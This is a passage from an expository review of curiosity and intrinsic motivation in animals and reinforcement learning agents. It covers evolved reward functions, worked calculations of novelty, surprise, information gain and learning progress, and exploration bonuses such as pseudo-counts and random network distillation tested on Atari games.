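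In these experiments, the researchers fixed how far the agent could plan and what it could remember, then searched for the reward that suited it best. Natural selection can change planning and memory as well. It could favour a drive to revisit neglected places or a better memory of where the animal has been, depending on the resources needed to build each in the brain. The simulations did not account for those resources.

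### Why a temporary reward would not be enough

Perhaps the agent needs only some early encouragement. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add shaping rewards, which can speed up learning without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number Φ (phi) and pays the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. If Φ rises towards a door, for example, a robot earns something for approaching the door and pays it back when it retreats. If it paid nothing for retreating, it might pace back and forth for ever to collect the payment for approaching.

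Eric Wiewiora later proved that shaping rewards are equivalent to starting the agent with different initial values, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that this makes them a poor model of curiosity, which lasts as long in animals as other primary rewards do. In the boxes world, the encouragement to open boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. The problem is deeper in the corridors, where the agent's model is faulty. The policy that looks best under a reward for worms gets the agent stuck, and a shaping reward can't get it out because it doesn't change which policy looks best.

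### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree

The second conclusion is that no hard boundary separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Singh and colleagues place all primary rewards on a continuum according to how directly they contribute to evolutionary success. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, but both only predict success. Barto compares this relationship to secondary reinforcement, with reproduction over many generations taking the place of a primary reward.

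In an earlier experiment, reported in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built a world with food in one corner and water in another. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that outperformed the best fitness-only reward also gave the agent less reward when it was thirsty. Thirst is a textbook example of a bodily drive in Hull's sense, and opening boxes for no food looks like play. In these worlds, both drinking and opening boxes were worth rewarding because they led to eating.

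This is a good argument if "intrinsic" means "remote from reproductive success", but it is weaker if the word refers to how the reward is calculated, as it usually does in machine learning. The rewards for a full stomach and a half-open box depend on the state of the body or the world, and a half-open box brings the same reward the thousandth time as the first. The reward for neglected actions depends instead on the agent's record of what it has done. By this standard, the boxes agent has an extrinsic reward for opening boxes and its apparent play is closer to repetitive practice, so only the foraging agent has something like curiosity.

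The two ways of sorting rewards still tend to agree. Barto's explanation is that an animal's surroundings change over the generations, but its internal machinery of memory and prediction stays much the same. Evolution can therefore attach reward to what that machinery registers, such as surprise, wherever the animal lives. He admits that the boundary is still hard to find in practice, just as it can be hard to tell from one experiment whether a scientist is doing basic or applied research.

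### What the search can't show about evolution

The experiments show that a reward for exploring can benefit an agent, but not that evolution would produce one. Singh and colleagues chose which features a reward function could refer to. They included the record of neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help, so the search only had to find that feature's weight. They also adjusted how quickly the boxes closed so that running between two boxes would work better than waiting at one.

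An exhaustive search tries every candidate on its list, so it can find a good one however isolated it is. Evolution has to get there through small inherited changes, and the intermediate forms must survive. The thirst experiment suggests this could matter, because fitness peaked sharply when thirst gave a hungry agent an extra penalty of 0.04 per step, and only a narrow range of penalties beat having none. The simulated worlds also contain no predators, so an agent that explores too much loses time but is not killed.

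The framework is more useful as a source of predictions. It implies that exploration should be more rewarding in species whose surroundings change between generations but stay stable enough within a lifetime for learning to be useful, and that animals that can survive with fixed habits should be less curious. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing species, but not by using grid worlds.

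### Rewards that a program learns

Later researchers replaced the exhaustive search with faster methods. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis point to the use of genetic programming, which evolves candidate reward functions as small programs. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjusted the reward function during the agent's life in small steps, each in the direction that should improve the designer's score.

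Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, removed much of the hand-picking. Their reward function is a neural network whose input is the agent's whole life so far, including every state, action and task reward. The agent learns only from the network's output. An outer process estimates how small changes to the network would alter the agent's learning and, as a result, its lifetime task reward. It then adjusts the network to increase that reward. Each new life begins with an untrained agent and a new task, so only the reward function passes from one life to the next.

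In one task the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a life of 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to go straight there, although no one had programmed it to reward novelty. Two hand-designed exploration bonuses kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal. In another task, the values of three objects changed from life to life, but one object was never worth having. The learned reward steered the agent away from that object, encouraged it to try the other two, and then favoured the better one. When the best object changed every 250 attempts, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current choice a few attempts before the change was due.

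Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent's body changes. They reversed the effects of its movements, so that "left" moved it right, or gave it four new diagonal moves. New agents could still learn what to do from the old reward function, even when they used a different learning algorithm. Rival methods that passed on a ready-made policy did poorly when the movements were reversed. This comes close to a direct test of Rolls's argument that genes do better to specify goals and leave actions to learning, and the result supports him. But when nothing changed, one rival method did better than the learned reward because its agents knew how to act from the start, so inheriting goals is better only if bodies or surroundings vary enough.

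Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, proposed that curiosity evolved because it exposes a young agent to experiences that benefit it later in life. They searched for programs that turn an agent's experience into a curiosity reward, assembling each from up to seven building blocks, such as neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance. To save computing time, they tested tens of thousands of candidates in environments that needed little computation, then tested only the promising ones in environments that needed more. Two of the programs they found were new and matched or outperformed published curiosity bonuses in tasks that ranged from navigating a grid to controlling simulated walking and hopping robots.

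Because the search spanned such different tasks, the formulas it selected are less likely to have succeeded only because they suited one particular environment. However, the building blocks came from human designs, and the language could express several published curiosity bonuses from the start. The search therefore shows that such formulas can outperform many similar alternatives, but not that evolution would invent them from nothing.

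### How a designer's bonus differs from a selected reward

A designer adds an exploration bonus to help an agent raise a score that is already part of its reward. An animal's reward function does not include reproductive success itself, only stand-ins for it such as food and novelty, and pursuing these can reduce reproductive success when conditions change.

The designer also tends to choose the formula by hand and adjust its weight to suit the few tasks of interest. An evolved reward had to work on average across all the environments where an animal's ancestors lived, including those where exploring was dangerous. A bonus that works well in one game may therefore be weak evidence of what selection would favour.

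Finally, designers usually want exploration to end once the agent has learned the task. A bonus for new states fades as the agent runs out of new states. The foraging agent needs its reward for exploring throughout its life because the worms keep moving, and this reward never fades because any action the agent neglects becomes worth trying again. Alet and colleagues gave each program in their search an input for how much of the agent's life had passed, so the search could find programs that made the agent less curious with age.

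## Novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress

The main candidates for what curiosity seeks are novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress. They are easy to confuse because a new thing is usually unexpected and informative too. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complain in *Novelty or Surprise?* that many researchers use those two words more or less interchangeably.

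Berlyne called properties such as novelty and surprisingness "collative" because they all depend on comparing one piece of information with another. Building on this idea, Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* defines a motivation as intrinsic if it depends on such comparisons and not on what the stimuli mean. By this definition, a taste for surprising events is intrinsic, unlike a taste for food. Novelty, surprise, information gain and learning progress each depend on a different comparison.

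Suppose an agent has three buttons, each of which shows a picture. The first always shows a circle, but the agent doesn't know whether it can also show a square. The second shows a star or a cross with equal probability. The third shows one of fifty photographs at random.

### Novelty

Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met a state. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define it as

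N(s) = −log p(s), where p(s) = (C(s) + 1) / (t + K)

Here C(s) is the number of times the agent has met state s, t is its total number of observations and K is the number of possible states. The added 1 and K give every state one imaginary visit at the start, so no state has zero probability. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

The three buttons have 54 possible pictures between them, so each picture starts with a probability of 1/54 and a novelty of 5.8 bits. Suppose the agent presses each button 100 times and each button's pictures come up about equally often. The circle now has a probability of 101/354 and a novelty of 1.8 bits, and the star has 51/354 and 2.8 bits. A photograph seen twice has 3/354 and 6.9 bits. The photographs are now more novel than at the start because the formula measures how rare each picture is relative to all the others, and each photograph will stay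 rare however long the agent keeps pressing.

Many other measures use the raw number of visits, for example as 1/(C + 1). By that measure every picture eventually loses its novelty, but a photograph takes 25 times as many presses as the star to do so. Both kinds of measure also ignore resemblance. A simple count treats a second photograph of the same dog as entirely new. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues say in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that similarity to familiar things should lower novelty and that forgetting should raise it.

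### Surprise

Novelty takes no account of what the agent was doing when the state appeared. Surprise does, because it measures how improbable an observation o was, given the preceding state s and action a:

S = −log₂ P(o | s, a)

Shannon surprise is one of 18 definitions of surprise that Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*. Machine-learning programs usually measure the size of the prediction error instead. If the agent's predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width, the squared error ranks events in the same order as Shannon surprise.

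To calculate surprise, the agent needs a belief about how likely each button is to show a circle. It starts with a uniform belief, Beta(1,1), under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If k of n presses of a button have shown a given picture, the agent predicts that picture on the next press with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

On the first press, this probability is 1/2 for both the circle and the star, so each carries 1 bit of surprise. After ten presses, the circle's predicted probability is 11/12, and seeing it again carries 0.13 bits. After 100 presses, the probability is 101/102 and the surprise is 0.014 bits. For the second button, the predicted probability of a star is 6/12 after five stars and five crosses, and 51/102 after fifty of each. Both equal 1/2, so the star still carries 1 bit. More presses will not reduce this, because the uncertainty comes from the button's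 randomness and not from the agent's ignorance.

An event can be novel without being surprising. In an example from Xu and colleagues, someone who knows that the fridge has gone for repair finds the kitchen unusual without it, but not unexpected. Modirshanechi and colleagues use a more exact example with letters. B makes up a quarter of the letters both in the repeating sequence AAABAAAB… and in a random sequence with the same proportions, so its relative novelty is 2 bits in both. Its surprise is also 2 bits in the random sequence, but it is zero in the repeating one for an observer who has learned the pattern and can predict every B.

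How surprising an event is depends on the observer's world model as well as the event itself, so it varies with what the observer can remember. For example, an observer who remembers only the last letter of a sequence may know that B follows A one time in three, but each B that follows an A still carries about 1.6 bits of surprise.

### Information gain

After 100 presses, the star-and-cross button still produces a full bit of surprise each time, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn about it. Information gain measures the learning directly, as the change in the agent's belief:

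G = ∫ π(θ) log₂ [π(θ) / π′(θ)] dθ

Here θ is the unknown probability that the button shows a particular picture, π is the agent's belief about θ before the observation, and π′ is its belief afterwards. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if the belief does not change. Neuroscientists often call this quantity Bayesian surprise.

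Modirshanechi and colleagues prove a relation that makes it easier to calculate. For each value of θ that the agent still considers possible, work out how surprising the picture would be to someone who knew that value. Average these figures over the agent's belief, then subtract the surprise the agent actually experienced. For the first two buttons this comes to

G = (1/ln 2) × [1/a + 1/(a+1) + … + 1/(a+b−1)] − log₂[(a+b)/a]

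where a is one more than the number of times the button has shown this picture, and b is one more than the number of times it has shown the other. After ten circles, a is 11 and b is 1. The sum is just 1/11, which gives 0.1312 bits, and subtracting the surprise of 0.1255 bits leaves 0.0056. After five stars and five crosses, a and b are both 6, the sum from 1/6 to 1/11 gives 1.063 bits, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.063.

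| Quantity, in bits | First press | After 10 presses | After 100 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the circle | 1 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| Surprise of the star | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gain from the circle | 0.44 | 0.0056 | 0.00007 |
| Information gain from the star | 0.44 | 0.063 | 0.0071 |

Information gain falls towards zero for both buttons, but more slowly for the random one. It falls even more slowly for the photographs, because the agent has fifty probabilities to estimate. If the agent initially treats the photographs as equally likely, seeing one again after it has appeared twice in 100 presses still provides 0.25 bits. An agent that seeks information will eventually leave a random source, but it can stay for a long time if the source has enough possible outcomes.

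A large surprise can also bring a large information gain. If the first button shows a square after ten circles, the agent receives 3.6 bits of surprise and gains 0.77 bits of information, more than it gained on its first press.

The numbers depend on the exact definition. Swapping the old and new beliefs in the formula changes the gain on the first press from 0.44 to 0.28 bits. Oudeyer and Kaplan instead measure the fall in the entropy (average surprise) of the agent's predictions. The unexpected square raises that entropy from 0.41 to 0.62 bits, so under their formula the agent would lose 0.21 bits of reward for finding out that it had been wrong. The goal of reducing uncertainty therefore conflicts with the goal of changing one's mind when the agent has been too confident.

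Information gain has another weakness, which *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls "posterior stubbornness". A belief based on many observations hardly changes with new ones. Suppose the second button has shown fifty stars and fifty crosses, and someone then rigs it to show only stars. After ten more stars, the agent still puts the probability of a star at 61/112, or 54 per cent, and each new star has given it very little information.

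### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which the agent's predictions or skills improve. Oudeyer and Kaplan express it as a difference between two averages:

LP = ⟨E⟩ earlier − ⟨E⟩ recent

where E is the prediction error. The averages must come from similar situations. Otherwise a robot that had been trying to predict how a leaf moves in the wind could earn a large reward by turning to stare at a white wall. Its errors would drop sharply, but it would have learned nothing.

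If we measure error as surprise, the agent's error on the first button falls from 1 bit to 0.13 bits over the first ten presses, or by 0.087 bits per press. Over the next ninety, it falls by only 0.0012 bits per press, so the button soon stops being rewarding. The error on the second button stays at 1 bit through all hundred presses, so the agent makes no progress on it.

The first press of the second button makes the agent's predictions slightly worse. If a star appears, the agent gives another star a probability of 2/3, although the true probability is still 1/2, and its average surprise on the next press rises to 1.08 bits. The agent still gains 0.44 bits of information from that first press. Its belief about the button grows more precise with experience, but its predictions can't improve because its starting guess happened to be right.

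Schmidhuber's 1991 formula instead compares the error on an observation with the error the agent would make on it after learning from it. On the first star, the error drops from 1 bit to 0.58, so progress is 0.42 bits. After fifty stars and fifty crosses, the next star still yields 0.014 bits. Like information gain, his formula therefore rewards the random button at first and then less and less, whereas the difference between averages gives the first press a slightly negative reward.

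Learning progress offers a way to explain why people and animals seem to prefer things that are neither too familiar nor too strange, as Dember and Earl's rats did. A simpler way is to pick an ideal level of error, E*, and reward the agent for staying close to it:

r = C₁ exp[−C₂(E − E*)²]

The constants C₁ and C₂ set the size of the reward and how quickly it drops off. Oudeyer and Kaplan object that the designer has to guess E*, and that a single value is unlikely to suit every kind of situation. A worse problem is that an agent with an ideal error of 1 bit would press the star-and-cross button forever. Rewarding learning progress doesn't require an ideal error level. In *Motivated Cognition*, Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017) illustrate the resulting behaviour with four activities, one already predictable, one too hard to learn, and two learnable at different speeds. The agent starts with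 the activity in which it improves fastest, moves to the slower one when its improvement levels off, and largely avoids the other two.

Gottlieb and colleagues cite a proof that exploring by learning progress can be equivalent to exploring by the number of visits, but works better when the environment changes or the agent's expectations are wrong. The equivalence makes sense because, if errors always shrink with practice at a known rate, the number of past attempts indicates how much is left to learn.

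### Novelty and surprise in human choices

Xu and colleagues designed a task in which people seeking novelty would behave differently from people seeking surprise. Participants saw an image with four grey discs below it. Clicking on a disc could bring up another image, and the aim was to reach a particular goal image. Seven of the other images formed a path to the goal. On each of these, one disc led forward, two led to one of three "trap" images, and one changed nothing. On a trap image, three discs led to a trap again, and the fourth led back to the start of the path. Participants had seen every image before they began, so novelty means how rarely they had seen an image during the task.

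Fourteen people took part, but two quit, so the analysis covered twelve. On their first search they needed 118 clicks on average to find the goal, although they had no feedback on whether they were getting closer. Clicking at random would take about 10,000. A preference for rare images explains how they could do so well. People kept falling into the traps, so the trap images quickly became familiar while images near the goal stayed rare, and seeking rare images therefore drew people towards the goal.

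Once participants had learned the way, they usually reached the goal in fewer than 20 clicks. After they had reached it five times, the researchers secretly swapped two of the images on the path, and the next search took 68 clicks on average. Participants kept using what they had learned about the unchanged images and quickly learned new responses to the two that had moved.

Xu and colleagues fitted a model called SurNoR (for surprise, novelty and reward) to these choices. It treats novelty as a reward and learns how much novelty each action will eventually lead to, separately from how well the action leads to the goal. Surprise speeds up learning rather than acting as a reward, and a highly surprising event changes the value of an action more than eight times as fast as an expected one. A big enough surprise makes the model discount what it learned before, so its beliefs don't become too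 hard to change.

The researchers compared SurNoR with eleven other learning models and with random choice. They fitted each model to eight participants and tested it on the other four, rotating the groups. SurNoR did best overall. During the first search, it predicted 51 per cent of clicks, compared with 46 per cent for the best surprise-seeking model and 25 per cent for guessing. A surprise-seeking model favours actions with uncertain results, while a novelty-seeking model will choose even a fully predictable action if it leads towards a rarely visited place. After the swap, models in which surprise sped up learning fitted better than otherwise similar models without this effect.

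EEG recordings from ten participants also separated novelty from surprise. Brain activity began to track novelty about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds before it began to track surprise.

The experiment is good evidence that novelty and surprise can play different parts in human learning, but it is small, and the task suited novelty seekers. Xu and colleagues accept that people might seek uncertainty rather than novelty if their task were to draw an accurate map. Participants also knew that a goal existed, so it made sense to look for it in places they had rarely visited. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence that people find novelty rewarding for its own sake than Wittmann and colleagues' experiment with photographs does.

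### Curiosity, interest and boredom

Novelty most closely matches the attraction people feel to an unfamiliar object, while surprise most closely matches their reaction to an unexpected event. Both explain brief attention better than lasting interest. Gottlieb and colleagues compare the curiosity that novelty and surprise produce to browsing the internet with no specific aim, and doubt that it can explain years of study or scientific research.

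Shannon surprise is also a poor measure of how surprised people feel. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, and so carries 20 bits, but an ordinary jumble of heads and tails would astonish few people. *Surprise* (2013) proposes that the feeling reflects how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Someone who comes home to find the walls a different colour is less surprised if their friends have been smirking for weeks, because a prank would explain the change.

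Information gain fits the wish to know the answer to a question if it means the gain a person expects, since curiosity comes before the answer. But in the trivia experiments that Gottlieb and colleagues review, people were most curious when they were moderately confident that they knew the answer, even though someone with no idea would usually have more to learn. The formula also doesn't account for what the information is about. A patient waiting for the result of a yes-or-no medical test can gain at most one bit, while learning which of fifty photographs was chosen provides 5.6 bits, but the patient will still care more about the test.

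Monkeys show a similar mismatch in another experiment from the same review. They could search a display for a hidden symbol that showed whether a reward was coming, although finding it didn't affect the reward. They searched most when the chance of a reward was 50 per cent and hardly at all when it was zero, as we would expect if they wanted information. But they also searched vigorously when they already knew the reward was certain and had nothing to learn from the symbol. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that looking at a sign of good news is itself rewarding.

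Learning progress best matches sustained interest, and its absence best matches boredom. It explains why a lesson can be boring when it is either too easy or hopelessly hard. Surprise can't explain this boredom, since people soon tire of tossing a fair coin even though every toss carries a full bit of information. But learning progress doesn't explain why a pianist may enjoy playing a piece she mastered years ago and no longer improves at. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow for a separate reward for familiar, predictable situations, which they count as intrinsic even though it would not usually make an agent explore.

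## How artificial agents are rewarded for curiosity

The three buttons in the earlier example could show only 54 pictures in total, so an agent could count how often it had seen each one. Video game screens vary far more. Researchers often test reinforcement learning agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and shrink each screen to a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 possible shades for each pixel, the number of possible pictures has about 17,000 digits. Almost any movement produces a picture the agent has never seen, so an agent that counted only exact matches would find nearly every screen equally novel, however long it played.

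Designers have two main ways around this. They can estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens, or they can train a neural network on the agent's experience and treat the network's errors as a sign that something is unfamiliar.

### Counting screens that never repeat

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, took the first approach and called their estimate a pseudo-count. The pseudo-count depends on a density model, a program that learns from past screens how probable each possible screen is. After training on many similar screens, the model gives a new one a fairly high probability even if that exact screen has never appeared.

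A probability is not yet a count, since 0.02 could mean 2 screens in 100 or 200 in 10,000. But the two cases differ in how much the probability rises when the model learns from the screen once more. In the first it goes from 2/100 to 3/101, or 0.0297. In the second it goes from 200/10,000 to 201/10,001, which is only 0.0201. Bellemare and colleagues work backwards from this rise. If ρ (rho) is the probability before the extra lesson and ρ′ the probability after it, they set ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1) and solve for N:

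N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

With a simple tally, this gives back the true counts of 2 and 200. With a density model for images, N need not be a whole number, and it can be above zero for a screen that merely resembles earlier ones. The agent's bonus is

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

or 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.035 when N is 2 and 0.0035 when N is 200.

The square root in the bonus comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus which shrinks as fast as 1/N can fade too early for the agent to find a nearly optimal policy reliably. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the information gain of a density model is never larger than 1/N. By Kolter and Ng's standard, an agent whose bonus is proportional to immediate information gain therefore explores too little.

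Researchers tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their agent waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the real count, although the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slowly during the second wait, when the chicken was not crossing, because the screen looks similar whether the chicken is at the bottom or the top. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but the one for the start was correctly the higher of the two.

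*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced that crude density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images much better. The theory requires the density model to learn more slowly as experience accumulates. Otherwise, each time the agent saw a familiar screen, the model would raise that screen's probability by a large amount, and the screen would still be treated as new.

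### Rewards for error and for improvement

Unlike a density model, Schmidhuber's first curious system, from 1990, took account of the actions that led to an observation. A world model predicted the next observation, a controller chose actions, and the controller's reward grew with the world model's error. As the world model learned, the error and the reward shrank, and the controller moved on to something else.

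The design assumed that a large error is a sign of something to learn. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, called this assumption optimistic, because errors can also stay large when events are random or the world model is too weak to predict them.

Schmidhuber's second design, described in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), rewards the controller for improvement in its world model. It adds a "confidence module" that estimates how large the world model's error will be in the present situation. At each step the controller acts, the world model adjusts to what happened, and the confidence module updates its estimate. If the expected error drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the controller receives a reward of 0.1, and if the expected error rises, the controller is penalized. A standard method called Q-learning then assigns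 credit to the earlier actions that led to each reward or penalty. The controller learns to head for places where the world model is likely to improve, even if it must first take several steps that bring no reward.

Schmidhuber tested a reward for improvement in the agent's world model. The agent explored an artificial world of 100 states that reacted to it partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. But he did not compare this reward with his earlier reward for error, so the experiment shows only that rewarding improvement works better than exploring at random.

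### Robots that seek learning progress

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues at Sony's laboratory in Paris put a similar reward into a physical robot. In *The Playground Experiment*, they placed the robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to handle. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, steers the robot towards situations in which its predictions are improving fastest.

Prediction errors are comparable only in similar situations, so Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, divide a robot's experience into groups of similar situations, called regions. Each region has its own predictor and error record. The robot usually picks an action that should lead to the region where errors have lately been falling fastest, but it occasionally acts at random so that it doesn't miss other regions.

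The robot's activities became more complex over time without a preset schedule. In a later experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, placed a robot among objects, only some of which communicated. The robot began with activities that involved no communication and later turned to interaction. They offer this as a model of how children might discover language while exploring, without a special drive to communicate. The experiment shows that a robot can develop this way, but it does not show that children do.

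In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity is especially useful when task rewards are rare or deceptive. A deceptive reward leads the learner away from the solution, much as the foraging agent stayed in one corridor because it remembered a worm there. A learner that ignores such rewards for a while may, for some other reason, learn the skill it needs.

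The rewards described so far all compare what happens with what the agent knows or expects. Oudeyer and Kaplan call these knowledge-based and distinguish them from competence-based rewards, which depend on how well the agent reaches goals it sets itself. A robot might predict exactly how a ball will roll and still be poor at hitting a target with it, so the two kinds of reward could lead it to practise different things.

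### Predicting only what concerns the agent

Learning progress is hard to measure when the input is a stream of images, and in 2017 Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it. Their paper *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* went back to rewarding prediction error, but changed what the agent has to predict.

An agent that predicts every pixel will make large errors whenever leaves move in the wind, and those errors bring it reward for something that makes no difference to it. Pathak and colleagues therefore wanted the agent to predict only things that it can control or that can affect it. Their intrinsic curiosity module does this in four steps:

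1. A neural network turns the screen before an action and the screen after it into two lists of 288 numbers, or features.
2. A second network, the inverse model, looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this task improves the features as well as the guesses.
3. A third network, the forward model, receives the first list and the action and predicts the second list.
4. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by a constant.

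Suppose the agent turns left in a corridor while leaves flutter outside a window. The whole corridor shifts to the right on the screen. A network trained to infer the action can use this shift, so its features have to capture where the walls are. The leaves don't help it infer the action, so training doesn't push the features to include them.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover things that affect the agent but are outside its control, such as a car with another driver. But an approaching car may be no more help than the leaves in guessing which way the agent has just turned, so the features may leave it out too. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warned that such features may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

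Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the shooting game *Doom*, where the game's only reward was 1 for finding a vest. From the farthest room, even the best route took about 350 steps. They found the curiosity reward crucial. Agents rewarded only for curiosity learned to walk down the corridors instead of bumping into walls.

An agent trained on *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward crossed a significant part of the first level. Clearing a wide gap can require the same action up to 12 times in a row. An agent picking at random from its 14 actions would choose that action 12 times in a row about once in 57 trillion attempts. Training on the first level also helped the curious agent explore later levels faster.

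### Imitating a random network

The intrinsic curiosity module still has to predict what comes next, which may be partly random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set the agent a prediction task with only one right answer for each screen. They used two neural networks. The first, the target, gets random settings at the start and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that has no useful meaning. The second, the predictor, sees the same screen and learns to produce the same list. The reward is the predictor's squared error:

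r = ‖predictor(s) − target(s)‖²

The predictor's error is low on screens similar to those it was trained on and high on others, so the error works as a measure of novelty. Like a pseudo-count, it reflects how similar a screen is to earlier ones, but it doesn't require a density model.

To test whether prediction error measures unfamiliarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. They then measured its error on new images of that second digit. As expected, the error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit.

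In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible image, and then nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this with the digits. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the reward does disappear over time as the predictor generalises, and that the method works only if the random network starts with suitable settings. The target also can't adapt to very dark or very bright pictures, so Burda and colleagues rescale each pixel using its running average and spread before either network receives it.

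### Disagreement between models

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposes training several forward models and using the variance of their predictions as the agent's reward. The models start with different random settings, and their predictions differ in unfamiliar places because no data from those places has corrected them.

Suppose three models predict that the next screen's brightness will be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, and the reward is the variance of their predictions, (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. If the brightness is always 0.5, all three models learn this and the reward falls to zero. If it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction under squared error is still 0.5, so the models can come to agree even though every prediction is wrong. The reward depends on how much the models have left to learn, which makes it similar to information gain.

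Running many models takes more computation than running one. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for the ensemble it tested and 2.65 million for the forward model of the intrinsic curiosity module.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For years the standard test of these methods was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer looks for keys and treasure in underground rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player may take hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that moves at random picks up the first key only once in several hundred thousand steps.

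Using pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues did better with random network distillation, reporting an average of 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. As far as they knew, no earlier method had beaten that human average without demonstrations by expert players or access to the game's internal memory. Training took 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

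The table gives average scores on six games with rare rewards. The third column gives the scores of agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen, with the rest of the system kept the same.

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
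| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus greatly changed the results in three games and made little difference in the others. In *Pitfall!*, rewards are so rare that no version of the agent found any. The agent that used next-screen prediction scored low in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it was distracted by randomness.

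Part of the success came from how Burda and colleagues combined the two rewards. Their agent has separate value functions for game points and novelty, so each can have its own discount factor (γ). It did best with γ = 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty. At those settings, a point 500 steps away counts for 61 per cent of its immediate value, while a novelty reward at the same distance counts for less than 1 per cent.

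In one long run the agent visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500. It rarely got this far because finishing the level requires saving keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. A player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate points for opening them. Curiosity gave the agent too little reason to do this. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

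Later programs scored much higher. In 2019 Go-Explore, from Uber's AI laboratory, averaged more than 43,000 points. It stored promising positions, reloaded them and explored from there, so it did not have to find its way back each time. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of a common Atari collection. Its curiosity reward combined random network distillation with a bonus for screens that were new within the current playthrough.

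Researchers were still building new methods on random network distillation in 2025. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the target's fixed answers with random draws from a normal distribution. This is meant to make the bonus more consistent and let designers calculate exactly how it declines. By then, designers had also begun adapting curiosity bonuses to train language models.

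### Agents with no reward except curiosity

In most of these experiments the agent also received points. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested curiosity by itself by training agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. They rewarded each agent for its error in predicting features of the next screen and used the game score only to measure the results.

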